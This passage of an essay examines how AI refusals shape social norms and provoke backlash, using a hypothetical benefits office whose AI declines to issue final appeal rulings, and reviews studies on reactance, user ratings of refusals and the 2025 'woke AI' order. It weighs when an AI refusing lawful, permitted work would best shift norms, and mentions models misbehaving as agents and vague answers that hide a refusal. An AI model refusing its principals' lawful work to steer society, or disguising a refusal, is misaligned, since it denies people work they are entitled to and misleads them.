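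A model can also learn to tie a behaviour to the setting in which it was trained. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats without software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap helps explain why the model misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools. A model that has seen refusals only in chat windows might similarly make final rulings instead of refusing when an office's software sends it the files.

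Developers can't reliably spot these problems by reading the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI system read training datasets and predict which failures would follow. It did well above chance, but the researchers don't think its predictions are reliable enough yet to guide the choice of training data.

### Delegation as a source of training data

Refusals and completions also affect later models indirectly, by changing what people do and then write about. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) describe a feedback loop in which developers train models on what people write and do, people let those models shape their decisions, and later models learn from the resulting behaviour.

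In the benefits case, the loop could begin when the second system takes over the appeals. The city rewrites its staff manual and stops advertising for appeals officers, and other offices ask how it cleared its backlog. Within a few years, much of the new writing about benefit appeals may describe machines deciding them. A model trained on that writing would tend to treat machine rulings as normal and might recommend them to offices that ask for advice.

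This differs from *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text lose information about the original human data. Developers can limit model collapse by keeping older text or paying people to write more. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that these remedies don't break the loop they describe, because the people writing the new text may already have changed their behaviour. For example, an official could write the whole of the new staff manual herself and still describe a procedure that exists only because of AI.

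Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno present the loop as a possibility to investigate. Most studies measure whether people consult AI or say they would, and few observe people handing over important decisions. They also expect the effects to vary, since people may distrust a model's advice and models may give different advice. The loop could even favour refusals, if systems that declined to make final rulings led more offices to keep their appeals officers and write about how those officers work.

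A non-blocking refusal does little to bring about that favourable version, because the office still delegates its appeals to another system. The refusal may add a transcript or a news story to the record, but the office's new routine produces manuals, reports and case files for years. Later models will keep learning that officials decide appeals only if some offices keep employing officials to decide them.

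## When refusals provoke backlash

*Backlash* is a reaction to a refusal that weakens the limit the developer wanted to support. The manager in the benefits case may dislike having her choice restricted by the first system's refusal and delegate more than she had planned, giving the second system the housing appeals as well. Psychologists call this response *reactance*. Managers elsewhere who already let machines rule on appeals may feel accused and defend the practice more firmly. Or a mayor who feels neither restricted nor accused may campaign against preachy software because doing so is popular, and stop the city from buying systems that decline lawful work.

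### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who believe they are free to do something want to do it more when somebody threatens that freedom. In an experiment he and his colleagues published that year, students rated four records and expected to choose one to keep. Those who then learned that the record they had ranked third was unavailable tended to rate it higher than before.

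Unlike Brehm's students, who couldn't get the record, the manager gets her rulings within an hour. Reactance theory allows two outcomes here. People can restore a threatened freedom by doing what somebody tried to prevent, so setting up the second system may be enough to end her irritation. Or she may end up more attached to machine rulings than if the first system hadn't refused.

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured reactance to a chatbot's advice. They asked 158 Americans to imagine, for example, that they had high blood pressure but meant to order fast food anyway. A direct chatbot told them what not to eat and what to eat instead. A polite one might say that it respected their choice and ask whether they had considered a salad. On seven-point scales, participants rated the direct chatbot 2.75 for threatening their freedom and 2.45 for making them angry,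 compared with 2.00 and 1.73 for the polite one. They also found the polite chatbot more persuasive (3.44 against 2.62), though some thought it boring. A third chatbot, which let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, angered people about as much as the direct one, so hinting at disapproval may provoke as much anger as stating it.

Even the direct chatbot's scores were well below the midpoint of the scale, which suggests mild annoyance at most. But participants only imagined the situation, and the chatbot gave advice without withholding anything. A refusal might provoke more reactance because it denies people help, or less because it doesn't tell them how to run their lives.

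### Resentment of people who refuse on principle

People may also resent a refusal that restricts nobody. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four experiments on reactions to people who refuse to take part in something on principle. In the first, participants who had made a speech against their own views disliked someone who had refused to make one, but observers who had made no speech preferred the refuser to someone who had obeyed.

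*Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes the fourth experiment in detail. Students imagined that a burglary had occurred and chose the most likely culprit from three photographs with descriptions. Two of the suspects were white. The third, a black man called Steven Jones, had a criminal record and no alibi, so the evidence pointed to him. Each student then saw a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either named Jones or refused to choose, saying it was offensive to make a black man the obvious suspect. The students rated how much they would like to work with that participant, how much they would like the participant as a friend, and how much they respected them.

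Some students had first written about a recent time they had shown a quality they valued, while the others had listed what they had eaten in the past two days. Monin and colleagues found that the first group did not reject the refuser. From this, they concluded that a refuser threatens the positive self-image of people who went along, and that people who feel secure in that self-image have less to defend. *Do-gooder derogation* (2011) adds that participants who had accused the black suspect disliked the refuser largely because they assumed the refuser would dislike them.

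These findings are not well established. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a replication database, lists two failed attempts to replicate them. One repeated the burglary experiment online with 75 people, in groups of 20 to 28, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe the literature on moral objectors in organisations as conflicting, since some of it suggests that an objection reaffirms shared values and wins observers' approval.

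If the effect is real, having another system available could make it worse. When the first system refuses, the manager has asked for machine rulings but has not yet used any, and without a second system she might never use them. Once the second system takes the job, she has gone ahead after a warning and has a decision to defend. Managers who have never delegated an appeal are more like the observers, and might think more highly of the system that refused.

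Current AI systems often give users a reason to feel judged. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, published in August 2026, examined how 16 models responded to 200 harmful requests. The models justified 70% of their refusals by calling the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, and cited the developer's rules in only 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. None of the models hedged. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate for new models had fallen to 0–4%.

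Some of the models' sympathy may also offend people. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and encouraged them to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. The paper argues that such concern can be as judgmental as open criticism, because it treats the request as a sign of illness. The paper did not test how users felt about any of these refusals, and the requests were much worse than asking for help with a backlog of appeals.

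### How users rate refusals

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a user enters a request, sees two models' answers side by side and votes for the better one. A refusal there resembles a non-blocking refusal, because the user often sees the other model do the task at the same time. Pasch (2025) analysed almost 50,000 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*.

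| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | (not applicable) |
| Ethical concern, then an attempt at the task | 38% | 27% |
| Refusal citing a technical limit | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers win only 36% of the time because many comparisons end in a tie. Users disliked both technical and ethical refusals, but they disliked the ethical ones more, even though neither kind gave them what they had asked for. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the system but hear an ethical refusal as a judgment on themselves. The votes can't confirm this because users didn't explain them.

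In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared styles of refusal more directly. They had 480 Americans imagine asking ordinary questions with a good or bad motive. For example, a participant might want classic jokes for a light-hearted book or to find ways to offend people. Participants then read an answer that helped fully, declined bluntly, declined with a reason, declined but offered something related, or gave only vague, general information.

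Participants liked full help best, whatever motive they had been assigned, and blunt refusals least. Vague answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as blunt refusals did, and refusals that gave a reason or an alternative fell between the two. Participants with a bad motive reacted worse to refusals than those with a good one. If real users react the same way, some of the angriest will be people the refusal should have stopped, so their anger is a poor guide to whether the refusal was justified.

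Developers' training may favour the styles that users dislike. Zheng and colleagues tested six models that score answers, five of them preference models. The models often gave vague answers the lowest scores of any type of refusal, and several ranked blunt refusals highest when the user had a bad motive.

### Disliking a refusal and rejecting its reason

Neither study shows that refusals weaken norms. A driver can resent a parking ticket and still think that people shouldn't park in front of fire stations. Similarly, the manager may vote for the system that did the work and still agree with the one that declined. Someone who is satisfied with a polite refusal may also go on delegating as before.

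Zheng and colleagues found that the style of an answer strongly predicted how ethically appropriate participants thought it was, even after accounting for the user's motive. They infer that a model's behaviour shapes people's ethical judgments. But participants rated how the model handled the request, not whether anyone should make such a request, so different answers would naturally receive different ratings. Monin and colleagues' finding has a similar limit, because someone can dislike a person who refused to name a suspect and still come to doubt that naming him was right.

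A test for backlash must therefore measure people's willingness to delegate as well as their opinion of the system. The robot experiments came closer to such a test because participants answered questions about the act itself. Their answers gave no sign that a refusal made theft seem more acceptable.

### From annoyed users to government policy

Governments and large customers irritated by refusals can impose rules in response. In February 2024, Google suspended the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after the chatbot depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as racially diverse and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google acknowledged that the model had become far more cautious than the company intended.

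On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its three examples of the behaviour it opposes is a refusal, in which a model would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The others are a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures and a model's answer about misgendering. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the supplier must pay for taking the system out of service.

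The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order does not forbid refusals in general, and suppliers can partly meet its neutrality requirement by disclosing the judgments built into a model. A developer that openly leaves final benefit rulings to officials should therefore be in a better position than one that hides such a limit. But the word "woke" can be applied broadly. Trump also used it to describe Anthropic in February 2026, shortly before the Pentagon acted against the company, although that dispute was about weapons and surveillance.

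The order is stronger evidence of backlash than the user ratings because it changed what the government would buy. But it is weaker evidence of what refusals in particular cause, since its complaints were mostly about what models had produced. The administration also opposed diversity programmes in many areas unrelated to AI, so the refusal about images was a memorable example for a policy that had other causes.

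### Weighing persuasion against backlash

A refusal can persuade some people and antagonise others, so its overall effect depends on how many react each way. Suppose 1,000 people see the first system's refusal, and afterwards 150 are less willing to delegate benefit rulings and 60 are more willing. That is a net shift of 90 people towards the system's position. Now suppose the system refuses condescendingly, with a lecture on compassion, and 120 people become less willing and 150 more willing. The net shift is then 30 people away from its position.

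| Version | Less willing to delegate | More willing to delegate | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful | 150 | 60 | 90 towards the limit |
| Condescending | 120 | 150 | 30 away from the limit |

The condescending refusal still persuades 80% as many people as the respectful one. A developer that counted only the people who agreed with the refusal would see a small drop and miss the reversal.

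The audience matters as well as the wording. If people who already delegate are more likely to feel accused, the 1,000 people in the example might divide like this:

| Audience for the respectful refusal | People | Less willing | More willing | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have not delegated appeals | 700 | 126 | 21 | 105 towards the limit |
| Already delegate appeals | 300 | 24 | 39 | 15 away from the limit |
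| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 60 | 90 towards the limit |

Suppose more offices delegate appeals but each group continues to react at the same rate. Once three quarters of the audience delegate, the backlash cancels out the support gained, and beyond that point the same respectful refusal reduces support for the limit overall. On these invented numbers, a developer that wants to support the limit should refuse early, while most offices don't yet delegate appeals and so have no such practice to defend.

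A simple count also gives everyone's reaction equal weight. If one of the 60 people who become more willing runs the state's purchasing office, she could have more effect than all 150 who become less willing. Political backlash can therefore matter even when few people are angry.

### Ways to refuse without provoking people

The simplest remedy is to refuse less often. Pasch used a moderation tool to check the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds, and it flagged only 30% of them as sensitive. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of comparisons, against 7% for the rest. Users therefore disliked even the refusals that were easiest to defend, so refusing less would help mainly by reducing the number of people who encounter a refusal. It would also give politicians fewer absurd examples to cite. But a refusal can be right even when the tool doesn't flag the request. The tool detects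 subjects such as violence and hate, and isn't designed to flag a city's request for benefit rulings.

A system can also decline only the objectionable part of a task, as the first system did when it offered to summarise the evidence and draft rulings. Research gives this approach some support, since users judged models much less harshly when they raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task. However, Pasch grouped partial answers with hypothetical and cautiously worded ones, and the vague answers in Zheng and colleagues' study only looked cooperative. Neither study separately measured reactions to a system that openly refuses one role and does the rest of the job properly.

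Giving a reason helps too, provided it doesn't accuse the requester. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often, and those that kept closer to the user's request also did slightly better. Stock apologies did badly, so bringing back "I'm sorry" would probably achieve little by itself. The first system could say that letting a machine decide people's benefits is wrong, but this implies that the manager has proposed something wrong. It could instead explain the same limit by describing its own role, saying that it leaves final rulings to officials so that claimants have somebody to hold responsible.

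People may accept a refusal more readily if the system appears to be applying a rule. In their last experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. This is a reason for a model to cite its developer's published policy when it refuses, rather than offer its own moral opinion. Both averages were below 50, so respondents did not rate the AI above the human even for applying existing standards.

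A published policy won't help much if people think it exists to protect the developer. In another of these experiments, some participants learned that the AI or executive checking a shoe company's ethics had previously put profit first. Their willingness to buy the shoes, on a seven-point scale, fell by about the same amount in both cases, from 4.85 to 3.49 for the AI and from 4.53 to 3.19 for the executive. These participants were all judging a company from outside, though, and none had just been refused a request.

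People seem to like being offered an alternative more than any other remedy, although the evidence is thin. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to read about robots that received dangerous orders, such as a supervisor telling a robot to lift a crate that was too heavy for it. Participants rated their trust in robots that obeyed at 2.84 out of 7. They rated robots that refused out of concern for people's safety at 6.11, and those that refused but suggested a safer method, such as fetching a trolley, at 6.20.

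The study found only a tiny gap between the two gentler refusals and didn't test a blunt one, so it can't show that either was better than a plain no. It does show that people can trust a machine more for refusing when the danger is obvious. The manager sees no such danger in her request, and the alternative she receives leaves her officials with several hundred drafts to read.

### Whether gentler wording weakens the message

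The vague answers that Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred gave no indication that the model was declining. By design, they looked cooperative but left out the useful details. If the first system had answered the city this way, the manager would have thought it was bad at benefit appeals and would not have learned that it was refusing. Anthropic's constitution rules out this kind of concealment, but a developer that trained its models purely for user satisfaction might end up with models that do it.

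Politeness need not have this drawback. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, people were about equally likely to say that the polite and direct messages made them stop and think, and they found the polite one more persuasive. Cox and colleagues also cite research by Mott and others in which people generally preferred robots to turn down inappropriate requests directly and formally. A refusal can be courteous to the manager and still state plainly that the system will not issue final rulings.

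Another technique from persuasion research is to remind people that they are free to choose. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which adding this reminder to a direct request made the request less threatening and more successful. The first system could tell the manager that the city is free to choose how it decides appeals. That would be true, and it would fit an objector who withholds only its own work. The system should not add that another system will do the job, because that would make its refusal seem pointless.

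A gentler refusal would also be a less costly signal if it saved the developer business, but in the benefits case the developer loses the contract however politely its system declines. A developer could test its wording by asking people, a day after they read a refusal, what the system would not do and why. If a gentler version annoys people less but fewer of them can answer, it has weakened the message.
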